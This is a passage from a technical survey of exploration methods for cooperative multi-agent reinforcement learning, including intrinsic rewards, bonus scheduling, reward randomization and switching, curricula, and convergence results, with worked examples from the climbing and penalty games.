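Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that intrinsic rewards can lead even a well-trained agent to choose noise over useful information. They study a single agent with an alarm that rings once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display running. The display shows random digits and colours that tell the agent nothing new. The paper proves that skipping the inspection is the best policy for two standard surprise rewards, and for a count-based bonus over 64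 or more steps. In a team, a teammate that still acts at random is a similar source of noise.

### Influence on teammates

Another group of methods rewards an agent for affecting its teammates. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pays agent i

Σ_j KL( p(a_j | a_i, s) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s) p(ã | s) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first distribution is what teammate j does after agent i's actual action, and the second averages over the actions ã that agent i might have taken instead. If a teammate always copies an agent that picks between two actions at random, that agent earns ln 2, about 0.69, at every step. It earns this whether the copying leads the team to a reward of 11 or of 5.

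In all three of the paper's experiments, agents rewarded for influence earned a higher collective return than agents without that reward, which in some cases did not learn at all. The experiments used social dilemmas, where each agent has its own reward, so they do not show whether rewarding influence helps a team with a shared reward escape a poor equilibrium.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward influence on what happens to a teammate rather than on what it chooses. Their first method, EITI, pays agent 1

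log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ],

where s₂′ is agent 2's next state. Suppose agent 2 can pass through a door only while agent 1 stands on a switch. If agent 1 has been on the switch in 5% of agent 2's attempts, a successful passage earns agent 1 log 20, or about 3. If it has been there half the time, a passage earns 0.69, and if it is always there, nothing. The bonus fades as the cooperation becomes routine.

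EITI pays for opening any door, useful or not. The second method, EDTI, multiplies the influence by the value of the result for agent 2:

u₂ + γ (1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂)) V₂(s′).

Here u₂ is agent 2's own novelty bonus, and V₂ is its expected future reward, including bonuses. The factor in brackets is 0.95 because the switch is occupied in 5% of attempts. If agent 2 has nothing to gain behind the door, V₂ is close to 0 and agent 1 earns almost nothing for influencing agent 2.

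In a four-room maze with a reward in only one room, agents trained with EITI still treated all three doors alike after 7,400 updates. EDTI was noisier at first but came to favour the useful door, and teams trained with it learned faster. In a simpler maze with one door, EITI was faster because every interaction was useful.

Results from that simpler maze also show that joint novelty alone may not be enough. PPO agents with separate policies failed to learn the maze with either an individual or a joint novelty bonus. A single controller with the joint bonus learned it, but more slowly than separate agents with EITI or EDTI.

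Another task by Wang and colleagues is more like the trap in the climbing game. Two agents on an island can collect nine treasures worth 10 each or attack a beast worth 300. The beast has eight units of energy and each agent has five, so an agent that fights alone loses. Searching for treasure efficiently also keeps the agents apart, so attacking looks like a bad choice to each of them. Agents trained with the influence rewards learned to catch the beast quickly, probably because each agent affects how fast the other loses energy when they fight together.

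How well these methods perform depends on how much data they get. Liu and colleagues ran the public code for EITI and EDTI on sparse-reward versions of both mazes and of a box-pushing task from the same paper. Both methods still scored zero after 3 million steps. Wang and colleagues had plotted their results against the number of updates, which does not show how many steps each update uses.

### Shared latent variables

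*MAVEN* (2019) lets agents change their behaviour together. At the start of each episode, it draws a random variable z, and all the agents' values depend on it for the whole episode. To stop the agents from ignoring z, it maximises the mutual information between z and the team's trajectory:

I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z | τ),

where H is entropy. A second network tries to identify z from the team's behaviour, and the whole team receives a bonus when it succeeds.

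In principle this suits the climbing game, because both agents can switch to A on the same signal and avoid the −30 penalty. But the mutual information does not depend on the reward. If z has two values, a team that plays (B, B) for one and (C, C) for the other already reaches the maximum mutual information, 0.69 nats, without ever playing (A, A).

Zheng and colleagues add that the agents still have to search the space of joint behaviour through z, which becomes slow in large tasks. The table above supports this: MAVEN earned less than QMIX, the method it extends, on all six sparse-reward tasks of Zhao, Pan and colleagues. It had the highest return on one of their other tasks, where every method learned quickly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that no exploration method is clearly best, and that a poorly matched intrinsic reward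 can leave a team worse off than no bonus.

### Shared goals in restricted state spaces

CMAE, a method by Liu and colleagues, gives the team a goal and rewards agents for reaching it. It relies on the fact that the task reward often depends on only a small part of the state. For example, two agents and a heavy box in a 15 × 15 grid can be arranged in about 11 million ways, but if the team is rewarded when the box reaches a wall, only the box's 225 possible positions matter.

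CMAE therefore counts visits in small subsets of the state's variables, such as the box's coordinates. It prefers subsets with low normalised entropy, where the team has concentrated its visits on a few values:

η_k = −Σ p_k(s) log p_k(s) / log |S_k|,

where p_k(s) is the share of visits to value s and |S_k| is the number of possible values. From a random sample of past states, CMAE then takes the one with the lowest count in the chosen subset as the goal. Over time it adds larger subsets.

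The agents have two sets of policies. Exploration policies learn from a bonus for reaching the goal, while the policies the team will finally use learn only from the task reward. Both sets learn from the same stored experience, so the final policies benefit from what exploration finds without learning to seek the bonus.

On sparse-reward versions of the two mazes and the box-pushing task, CMAE solved all three in every run, while four other methods, including Q-learning with a count-based bonus, scored zero. On two small StarCraft battles with sparse rewards, CMAE won 48% and 44% of games, compared with at most 20% for QMIX with a count-based bonus. Results varied widely between runs. On the first battle, CMAE's win rate fell to 25% without separate exploration policies and to 9% when it counted full states instead of subsets.

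CMAE misses goals that can't be described with a small subset of variables. In a third battle with sparse rewards, where the team must scatter the enemies and fight them one by one, neither CMAE nor any of the other methods won a game. With dense rewards, CMAE won 81% of games in the same battle and Weighted QMIX won 92%. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also raises concerns about how well CMAE scales and the domain knowledge it requires.

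### Counterfactual conditional likelihood rewards

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, from 2026, tries to pay each agent only for its own contribution to joint exploration. It compares an agent's actual observation with a counterfactual in which the agent had stood still and kept its previous observation õ_i:

r_i = log p(o_i | o_−i) − log p(õ_i | o_−i),

where o_−i are the teammates' observations.

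Estimating these probabilities directly would require a model of the joint observations, which keep changing as the agents learn. Instead, a fixed random network compresses each agent's observation to four numbers, and the algorithm joins these into one vector for the team. It measures the distance from the actual vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the episode so far, does the same for the counterfactual vector, and takes the larger distance as a radius. It then counts how many of the agent's own past observations lie within this radius of the actual observation (n_act) and of the counterfactual one (n_cf). The reward is

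r_i = ψ(n_act + 1) − ψ(n_cf + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

In practice, the bonus favours unfamiliar observations, although the paper describes it as rewarding consistency with the team. The formula gives a higher reward, r_i, for observations in crowded regions, which fit what the team has already seen. But the algorithm reverses the sign of r_i before rewarding the agents, then applies a function that keeps the result positive and caps it at 5. An agent that moves from a place with 10 neighbours to one with 2 has an r_i of −1.43 and receives 1.64, while an agent that moves the other way receives only 0.21.

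The paper tests the reward with MAPPO in a rover task, with 10 runs per setting. Rovers earn a team reward at the end of an episode only if enough of them observe a point of interest at the same time. In the hardest setting, there is one distant point, and all the rovers in a team of three to six must observe it at once, so the team's reward is either 0 or 1. Agents with a bonus for the variety of their own observations failed, and maps of their movements show them crowding into the same areas. Agents with the counterfactual reward found the point and learned to observe it.

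Rovers trained with a mixture of the two bonuses learned faster in easier settings with two points of interest and teams of up to ten. This advantage shrank when there was only one point of interest. The best weight for the individual bonus was 0.5 in settings where that bonus worked moderately well alone and 0.1 where it failed alone.

The rover task also multiplies the counterfactual reward by the value of a point of interest when a rover comes within range, so the bonus carries some information about the task. A team that sends too few rovers to a point gets no reward but isn't penalised, so these experiments show that the counterfactual reward helps a team find a joint behaviour, but they don't test whether it overcomes a penalty for failed attempts. According to the paper, the estimates will probably become less accurate as teams grow.

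### Tests on tasks with a penalty

The clearest comparison of exploration methods on games with a trap comes from Zhao and colleagues, who proposed OptiMAPPO, the policy-gradient method that ignores negative advantages. They tested MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, which adds random noise to MAPPO's advantage estimates. They also tested CMAE on a version of the box-pushing task that penalises agents for not pushing at the same time. The table shows the returns, and a dash means the method was not tested.

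| Task | MAPPO | NA-MAPPO | MAVEN | CMAE | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 175 | 175 | 175 | – | 275 |
| Penalty game, k = 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | – | 250 |
| Penalty game, k = −25 to −100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – | 250 |
| Box-pushing with a penalty | 0 | – | – | 1.6 | 1.6 |

MAVEN and NA-MAPPO both found a best corner when k = 0 and failed only when a mismatch was heavily penalized, so they did not fail because the best joint action was hard to find. We would expect this of teams that find the best action and then abandon it. Noise in the advantages makes an agent's choices more varied but averages out over many updates, so A remains worse on average against a partner that plays B.

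CMAE's success shows that exploration can sometimes overcome a penalty, and its goals probably explain why it succeeded. The box moves only when both agents push, so a goal that specifies a new position for the box rewards only joint pushes. As the exploration policies learn to reach such goals, a growing share of the recorded pushes succeed and pushing looks better on average, whereas extra random attempts would add mostly failures. EMC's results on the grid with a penalty of 2 may have a similar cause, because its bonus drew the agents towards places where they affect each other.

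An exploration bonus can therefore help with actions that agents find and then abandon, as well as those they never find, if it makes teammates try the abandoned actions together often enough to change the averages. A state-based bonus cannot guide exploration in the climbing game, because the game's single state looks the same whatever the agents do. Zhao and colleagues did not run CMAE on this game, and they note that their version stores its values in a table, which becomes impractical in large tasks.

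### Strong correlation without high reward

Several of these methods assume that agents cooperate better when their behaviour is more strongly linked. But Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *PMIC* that agents' behaviour can be strongly linked even when their joint behaviour is poor.

In the climbing game, if two agents follow a shared signal so that both play B half the time and both play C the other half, the mutual information between their actions is 0.69 and they earn 6 on average. If they switch between A and B instead, the mutual information is the same and they earn 9. If they always play (A, A), they earn 11, but the mutual information is zero because their actions never vary. If the bonus for mutual information has a weight above about 2.9, switching between (A, A) and (B, B) scores higher than always playing (A, A).

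Li and colleagues tested the objection on Wildlife Rescue, in which two agents move around and choose which of three animals to rescue. The payoffs are nearly those of the climbing game, with the animals replacing actions A, B and C. Two methods that maximise mutual information, VM3 and SIC, ended at the worse joint behaviours more often than Li and colleagues' method. By both methods' measures, agents that rescued B or C together were at least as strongly linked as agents that rescued A.

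Their method, PMIC, strengthens the link only in good episodes. It keeps two stores of experience. An episode enters the positive store if its return is higher than the recent average and higher than the worst episode already there. All others enter the negative store. PMIC then estimates the mutual information between the state and the joint action separately from each store, and pays the team

r = α I_positive − β I_negative,

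where α and β are weights. The first term draws the agents towards the behaviour in their best episodes, and the second pushes them away from their usual behaviour.

Both terms had an effect. When Li and colleagues trained the first estimator only on episodes where both agents rescued A, new agents quickly learned to rescue A. When they trained it on episodes where both rescued C, new agents learned to rescue C, which directly supports the objection. In another test, they added only the second term, after 2 million steps, to a team stuck on a worse animal, and its return rose above that of a team without the term.

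Plain mutual information can still help when there is only one good way to cooperate. In a predator-prey task with 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3 learned to hunt together, although VM3 took three times as long. EDTI addresses the same objection by weighting influence by its value to the teammate, so influence without a benefit earns little reward.

PMIC's first term cannot guide the team toward behaviour it has never produced, because the positive store contains only episodes the team has already had. This makes it more like optimism about teammates than exploration, and it probably has the same weakness with random rewards, since a lucky episode enters the positive store as easily as a well-played one. The climbing game has only one state, so the mutual information between state and joint action is zero for every policy, and PMIC would give no guidance there. Li and colleagues offer no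 theory of when the method converges, and they report that its results depend strongly on the choice of α and β.

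## Setting the size and duration of a bonus

A bonus has to be large enough to change what the agents do and fade before it distorts what they finally learn. In the penalty game with k = −25, we can calculate both limits exactly.

### The window in the penalty game

Against a teammate that chooses uniformly at random, A earns −5 on average and B earns 0.67. If the algorithm adds a bonus b only when the team plays (A, A), A's average becomes (b − 15)/3, which is higher than B's only if b exceeds 17, nearly twice the best reward in the game. Only differences in the bonus between joint actions matter, since adding 17 to every cell would raise all the averages equally.

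A bonus must be larger if it comes late. If the teammate has settled on B and explores 10% of the time, it plays A only once in 30 steps on average, so b has to exceed 71 before A looks better than B.

Policy-gradient learners need a bonus of less than 17 because they change their policies gradually. With b = 10 and uniform starting policies, the first step still favours B but makes C less likely. Since A loses 25 only when the teammate plays C, A's average reward soon exceeds B's, and exact gradient ascent then moves towards (A, A).

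The upper limit applies to bonuses on joint actions other than (A, A). If a bonus of more than 8 remains on (B, B), that pair earns more than 10 and becomes the best joint action under the altered reward. In a team that already plays (A, A), neither agent gains by switching to B alone, because it would still earn 0. But if each agent receives its own bonus for playing B, a bonus above 10 makes switching alone worthwhile.

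The team no longer needs the bonus once A is each agent's best reply under the true reward. In the worst case, the teammate plays A with probability p and C otherwise. A then earns 35p − 25 and B earns 0, so p has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold falls to 57% if the teammate splits the remaining probability evenly between B and C, and to 17% if it plays only A and B. Once both agents play A more than 71% of the time, ordinary learning leads them to (A, A). If the bonus is removed before that, they may slide back to (B, B).

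For the climbing game, the same calculation gives a bonus on (A, A) of more than 24 for the row agent and more than 30 for the column agent. Both agents should play A at least 77% of the time before the bonus ends.

### Three ways a bonus goes wrong

Too large a bonus can lead agents to pursue it at the expense of the task. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 27 agents to fight a simulated battle. The team's average return was 0.43 without a bonus, below 0.2 with a bonus weight of 0.3, and close to zero with a weight of 0.5. When this happens, the total reward rises while the task reward stalls or falls, so it is important to log the two separately.

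The bonus may also never fade because it responds to noise, as some prediction-error bonuses did in Zheng and colleagues' grid. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to bonuses mixing uncertainty that more data can reduce with randomness that it cannot. In the logs, the average bonus levels off above zero, often in the same few states, while the return stays flat.

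Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus for information gain, meaning the reduction in uncertainty about how the environment works, shrinks to zero as the agent learns. For example, when an agent watches tosses of a fair coin without knowing that it is fair, its squared error in predicting the next toss stays at about 0.25, but the expected information about the coin's bias falls from 0.19 nats for the first toss to about 0.005 after a hundred. The proof covers a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. In a team, a teammate that is still learning changes the results of an agent's actions, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

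Finally, teammates can react to one agent's exploration as if the joint behaviour had failed. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* describes teams whose coordination collapses in this way. Suppose both agents play A in the penalty game, and a bonus then draws the row agent to C a fraction e of the time. The column agent's average payoff for A is 10 − 35e, so it does better with B once e exceeds 29%. If it switches, the team loses the best pair of actions even if the row agent later stops exploring. This problem shows up as a drop in return that starts when one agent's bonus rises and continues after the bonus falls.

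### Fixed decay and potential-based shaping

The simplest way to phase out a bonus is to multiply its weight by a factor slightly below 1 after each update. However, the weight then shrinks whether or not the agents have adopted the new joint behaviour. For example, a bonus on (A, A) that starts at 34 and halves every 1,000 updates falls to 17 after the first 1,000, whether the agents by then play A 90% of the time or 30%. When the new joint behaviour is known, it is safer to make each reduction depend on how often the agents play it. When it isn't known, we can lower the weight in a copy of the training run and check whether the return drops.

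Potential-based shaping needs no withdrawal. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. Every joint policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and so no agent's gain from changing its policy alone is affected. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the Nash equilibria stay the same. They also showed in experiments that shaping changes how agents explore, and so can change which equilibrium they reach.

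Peshkin and colleagues' two-stage game offers a safe reward of 5 or entry to a second state, where the agents receive 10 for matching actions and −10 otherwise. If the second state has a potential of 6 and every other state has 0, with γ = 1, shaping adds 6 to the reward for entering and subtracts 6 on leaving. A Q-learner that starts with all estimates at zero first values entering at 6 and the safe option at 5, so it keeps entering for a while, which gives both agents practice at matching. Once their estimates for the second state include the penalty for leaving, the advantage disappears. If the agents have learned to match by then, they continue to enter. Otherwise, the first agent returns to the safe reward. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that, for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which explains why its effect is temporary.

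Like the state-based bonuses discussed earlier, a potential that depends only on the state cannot help in the penalty game or the climbing game. A poorly chosen potential can steer a team towards the worse equilibrium. Unlike potential-based shaping, novelty bonuses generally aren't guaranteed to preserve the game's equilibria, because later rewards don't cancel them out.

### Tying the bonus to the team's return

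Oh and colleagues let the team's progress set the weight. At training iteration k, the weight is

β(k) = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × σ(κ (R_target − R(k))),

where R(k) is a running average of the team's return, σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharp the transition is. The weight is close to β_max when returns are far below the target and close to β_min when they are far above it.

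The target matters most when a team can settle at a poor equilibrium. In the 25-step penalty game, the safe pair earns 50 and the best pairs earn 250. With a target of 150 and κ = 0.05, the bonus weight is 99% of the way from its lower to its upper value for a team at the safe pair, and 1% of the way for a team at a best pair. With a target of 30, the figure for the safe pair is only 27%, so the schedule removes most of the bonus while the team still needs it.

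A second mechanism scales the weight for each agent according to how steady its bonus is. If agent i's bonus has mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, its signal quality is

RSQ_i = μ_i² / (μ_i² + σ_i²),

and the algorithm multiplies β by 1 + λ(RSQ_i − 0.5), with a lower and an upper limit. With λ = 3, an agent whose bonus has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a quality of 0.8 and gets 1.9 times the weight. If the standard deviation is 2, the quality is 0.2 and the agent gets only a tenth of the weight. The idea is to limit exploration by agents whose bonus is mostly noise. For the bonus itself, Oh and colleagues use the learned travel time described earlier.

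Oh and colleagues tested this with 10 seeds per method on seven tasks: a narrow corridor that eight agents must cross from both ends, a chase with six predators, two battles and three simulated robots. The table shows average returns.

| Task | No bonus | Fixed weight 0.1 | Schedule only | Signal quality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Chase | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
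| Battle, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| Battle, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Ant robot | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
| Cheetah robot | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

The full method's clearest gain over a fixed weight is 39%, in the chase. It gains 17% to 20% on the ant tasks and 5% on the cheetah. In both battles the difference is about 1% or less, which is not statistically significant. The difference in the corridor is not significant either, because the results with a fixed weight varied so much (a standard deviation of 708, against 224 for the full method).

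In the battles, the schedule barely changes the weight, because returns stay below 1 while κ = 0.01 spreads the transition over about 590 units of return. By the formula, the weight stays at 0.40 throughout the larger battle, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly constant. In the corridor, the formula gives 0.46 at the final return of 190, close to the maximum of 0.5, but Oh and colleagues report that the weight had fallen almost to its minimum by then. The minimum is above zero on every task, so the final policies are still trained partly on the bonus.

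The paper proves that the schedule settles at a single weight if

κ (β_max − β_min) × S / 4 < 1,

where S is the largest change in the team's long-run return per unit of β. In the corridor this requires S to be below 1,000. The return there rose by about 1,200 between no bonus and a fixed weight of 0.1, a rate of 12,000 per unit. That interval lies just outside the schedule's own range, but it shows that the condition may not hold on every task. The paper checks the condition only on a battle. The theorem also says nothing about which equilibrium the team reaches.

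How well scaling by signal quality works depends on the type of bonus. In the corridor, the average return was between −1,097 and −1,626 with bonuses for random actions, unfamiliar observations or rarely visited states. Oh and colleagues explain that these bonuses were equally noisy for all agents, so the scaling did not distinguish between agents. That left only the schedule, and the schedule alone earned −552 with the travel-time bonus, so the other bonuses were probably also worse in themselves. The method replaces one weight with ten settings, and the paper adjusted six of them by task or type of task.

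### Exploring only while task performance holds

EFXplorer, the method of the epigraph-form paper, comes from the same laboratory and uses the same kind of bonus. It maximises the bonus on the condition that the task return does not fall below that of the previous policy, instead of adding the bonus to the task reward.

Each agent has an exploration budget, which is the amount of bonus it should collect in an episode. At every step, the algorithm compares two numbers:

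- The task advantage, which says how much better than expected the joint action was for the task.
- The exploration surplus, which is the bonus the agent expects to collect in the rest of the episode, minus what remains of its budget.

At each step, the agent learns from the task if the task advantage is lower than the surplus, and from the bonus if the surplus is lower. For example, if a novel action has a task advantage of −2 and the surplus is 1, the agent learns from the −2 and becomes less likely to repeat the action.

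After each round of training, the algorithm looks for episodes whose task return is above a reference, which is a moving average. From these it picks the one with the most bonus and moves the budgets part of the way towards that episode's bonus. If no episode beats the reference, the budgets stay the same. When the reference was the best return so far, a single lucky episode could raise it too far, and exploration slowed.

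The paper compares EFXplorer with a weighted sum of task reward and bonus. In its corridor task, the sum worked well with a weight of 0.1 but less well with 0.02 or 1. In a battle of five against six, EFXplorer reached a normalised return of 0.80 after 20 million steps and won 60% of games, while the weighted sum stayed near 0.3 with weights of 0.1 and 1. EFXplorer's agents stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time.

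The gains are much smaller elsewhere. For a chase task and a task where four agents turn a heavy rod, the scores are average returns over five settings of each method, with five seeds per setting. EFXplorer scored 1.00 on both tasks, while the weighted sum scored 0.99 on the chase and 1.00 on the rod. EFXplorer reached 80% of the reference return 4% sooner in the chase and 14% sooner with the rod. The weighted sum did well on average over weights from 0.01 to 1, so choosing the weight was not much of a problem on these two tasks. On the robot tasks, EFXplorer did as well as the alternatives or slightly better. It takes about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO and needs twice the memory.

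### Can a no-loss rule block the way out?

Leaving an equilibrium usually costs reward at first, so a rule against losses may keep a team there. How much depends on the game. Suppose both agents in the penalty game are at (B, B) and each starts to play A with probability p. The team earns

2 − 4p + 12p²,

which falls to 1.67 at p = 1/6 and is back at 2 when p = 1/3. A rule that tolerated a loss of a third of a point would let the team through. In the climbing game, the same move earns 7 − 74p + 78p². This falls to about −10.5 and does not recover to 7 until each agent plays A 95% of the time, so no reasonable tolerance would be enough.

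EFXplorer's rule is less strict in practice than its stated constraint. An agent that is behind its budget learns from the bonus even when the task advantage is negative, as long as its shortfall exceeds the size of that disadvantage. At (B, B) in the penalty game, a lone attempt at A has an advantage of −2, so the agent would learn from the bonus if its shortfall were more than 2. In the climbing game, the shortfall would have to be more than 37. Because the bonus is never negative, the shortfall at the start of an episode cannot be larger than the budget. In the battles, budgets averaged between 0.9 and 2.6, though rewards there are on a different scale.

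The paper tests whether EFXplorer permits temporary losses only when the team recovers them within an episode. It examines steps where the immediate task advantage is negative but the longer-term estimate is positive. In a task where four agents push a heavy package, the agents learned from the bonus in 80% of these steps after 6 million steps of training, compared with 21% when budgets were fixed at their initial values. The normalised returns were 0.76 and 0.16, respectively. The paper also adapted an earlier safety method that treats any temporary drop as a violation, and this version learned nothing on the same task.

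A detour around a teammate in a corridor leads to higher reward a few steps later, but a lone switch to A in the penalty game does so only after the teammate has learned to switch too, which may take many updates. The paper has no experiment on this kind of loss. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection to methods that search for new strategies under a reward constraint. Different equilibria can have very different payoffs, so a fixed reward requirement can rule some of them out.

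### Changing the task reward, then restoring it

Instead of adding a bonus, one can train agents on a different task reward that makes the good joint behaviour easier to learn, then continue training on the true reward.

Reward randomization, proposed by Tang and colleagues, trains a team on each of many random versions of the reward, evaluates all the teams under the true reward, and fine-tunes the best one on it. Their theorem for the two-action stag hunt assumes that the four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and that the starting policies are also random. The chance of finding the stag equilibrium after N runs is then at least 1 − 0.6^N, whatever the penalty for hunting the stag alone. Six runs therefore give at least a 95% chance, while ordinary restarts need about 15,600 runs for the same chance when the penalty is 100.

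The exact chance of success appears to be slightly lower. The proof assumes that the agents reach the stag whenever both initially move towards it. In a quarter of the random games, however, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so they end up choosing different actions. Counting these games as failures gives a success rate of 3/8 per run. The chance of at least one success in N runs is then 1 − 0.625^N, and a 95% chance takes seven runs instead of six.

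The number of runs needed to find a best joint action grows with the number of joint actions. Suppose we draw every payoff in a three-by-three shared-reward game at random and start from uniform policies. No joint action is favoured in advance, so a run ends at each of the nine with probability 1/9. At that rate, finding the climbing game's one best joint action with 95% probability takes 26 runs, and finding either of the penalty game's two takes 12. With five agents and five actions each, finding a single best joint action would take over 9,000 runs.

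Reward randomization is manageable in larger tasks because their rewards usually depend on a few events, and Tang and colleagues randomize only the weights of those events. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a grid each earn 5 for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for eating an apple. Reward randomization with fine-tuning always found the best strategy, in which the agents meet first and then chase the monster together. Six other methods did worse, including a count-based bonus, MAVEN and plain policy gradient with a shared reward. In a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game where players grow by eating smaller cells, Tang and colleagues' method earned 4.3 against 3.8 for parallel training without randomization when losing mass was penalized, and 8.9 against 3.3 when it wasn't. These experiments used three seeds. They are only indirect evidence about teams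 with a shared reward because each agent had its own payoff.

Fine-tuning on the true reward is useful because a policy learned under an altered reward may not be an equilibrium of the true game, and because further training can improve the policy. In the second Agar.io setting, fine-tuning raised the reward from 6.0 to 8.9. Tang and colleagues recommend training only the critic at first, with the policies frozen, because a critic that has learned values for the altered reward would give misleading advantage estimates.

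Reward switching, from Zhou and colleagues, learns one strategy after another and does not require knowing which events the reward depends on. When it trains a new strategy, it checks how likely each episode would have been under the strategies it has already learned. If the episode is unlikely under all of them, the agents learn from the task reward. Otherwise they get no task reward and learn from an intrinsic reward for acting differently from the earlier strategies. In the penalty game, if the first run ends at (B, B), episodes of playing B bring no task reward in the second run, so the team has to try other actions.

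Zhou and colleagues switch between the task reward and an intrinsic reward instead of adding a diversity bonus to the task reward. The policy that maximizes the sum may not be a local optimum of the task, so the bonus weight would have to decline. There would also be a separate weight to tune for every earlier strategy. With switching, the intrinsic reward disappears by itself once all episodes are different enough from the earlier strategies.

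In 20 rounds on Monster-Hunt, reward switching found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting at an edge, and the best one, chasing it together. Plain policy gradient with restarts and a bonus for unfamiliar states found only apple-eating. Reward switching missed the chase when either the switching or the intrinsic rewards were removed. In a second game, where two agents must keep stepping on a moving light together, the full method found the best strategy in its second round. However, each poor equilibrium may take a full training run to rule out. Zhou and colleagues also have all agents share one policy, which does not suit tasks where agents need different roles.

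A curriculum changes the reward in a planned order. *Curriculum Learning for Relative Overgeneralization* (Shi and Peng, 2022) introduced CURO, which first trains a team on versions of the task made easier by adjusting the reward function. It then transfers the learned values and stored experience to the harder version. QMIX trained this way learned tasks with strong relative overgeneralization that Weighted QMIX and QPLEX could still fail.

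The penalty game shows why this can work. Standard algorithms already reach the corners when k = 0, and once the agents agree on A, we can restore the penalty. In the worst case, A remains the best reply only if the teammate plays it with a probability above |k|/(10 + |k|), which is 71% for k = −25 and 91% for k = −100. If the agents still explore at random, A remains the best reply at k = −100 as long as the teammate explores less than about 25% of the time.

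A designer using a curriculum must know which part of the reward creates the suboptimal equilibrium, so as to remove that part first. Reward randomization requires only a list of the events that earn or lose reward, and reward switching requires neither that knowledge nor the list, but both methods take more training runs than a curriculum.

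## What has been proved about reaching the best equilibrium

The theorems discussed so far either guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one, as for policy gradients, or require deterministic rewards and transitions, as for distributed Q-learning. Other learning rules provably reach the best equilibrium under different assumptions about what the agents observe and what the game must satisfy. Some of the proofs bound the learning time, while others hold only in the limit.

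### Content and discontent agents

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a learning rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. One of their examples is a wind farm, where engineers poorly understand how the turbines affect each other's power output.

Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent. Payoffs u lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small number, and c is a constant larger than the number of agents n.

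1. A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise tries another action at random.
2. A discontent agent picks any action at random.
3. If a content agent repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
4. In every other case, the agent's latest action and payoff become its benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

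To use the rule in the climbing game, we can rescale each reward r to u = (r + 30)/42. With ε = 0.01, an agent then accepts a reward of 11 with probability 90%, 7 with probability 58% and −30 with probability 1%. Suppose both agents are content at (B, B) and one tries A. Both receive −30 and almost certainly become discontent, so neither has to wait for the other to switch first. They then choose actions at random until they settle again, and they can land on (A, A) together.

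The proof compares how rare each kind of change is. If the probability of a change shrinks like ε^x as ε falls, x is its resistance. Leaving any settled joint action has resistance c, because one experiment is enough to make everyone discontent. Settling on a joint action when everyone is discontent has resistance n − W, where W is the sum of the agents' payoffs from that joint action. All settled joint actions are therefore equally hard to leave, but those with higher W are easier to reach. As ε approaches 0, the share of time the agents spend at the joint actions with the highest W approaches 1.

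The rule maximises the total payoff whether or not the result is an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual cooperation, although each agent would gain by defecting. In a shared-reward game, the best joint action is always an equilibrium, so the rule selects one.

The theorem gives no learning time, and a calculation for the climbing game shows that learning can be very slow. For small ε, the team spends about (1/ε)^0.19 times as long at (A, A) as at (B, B). With ε = 0.01, this factor is only 2.4. Raising it to 100 requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and each agent would then experiment less than once in 10²¹ steps.

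A different rescaling helps a great deal. In a shared-reward game, any increasing function of the reward keeps the best joint action best. If the function maps 11 to 0.99, 7 to 0.49 and all other rewards to smaller values, ε = 0.01 gives a factor of about 100, and each agent experiments about once every 10,000 steps. The designer needs to know roughly where the best reward lies to choose such a function.

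The game must also be interdependent. From any joint action, every group of agents must be able to change the payoff of someone outside the group. Marden and colleagues give a two-agent game in which only one agent affects the other, and the rule can settle at a total payoff of 0.75 when 1 is available. The climbing game is interdependent, but a task that gives a reward only when every agent plays its part is not, because no agent can change the reward while a teammate is playing the wrong action. The theorem therefore does not cover many tasks with sparse rewards.

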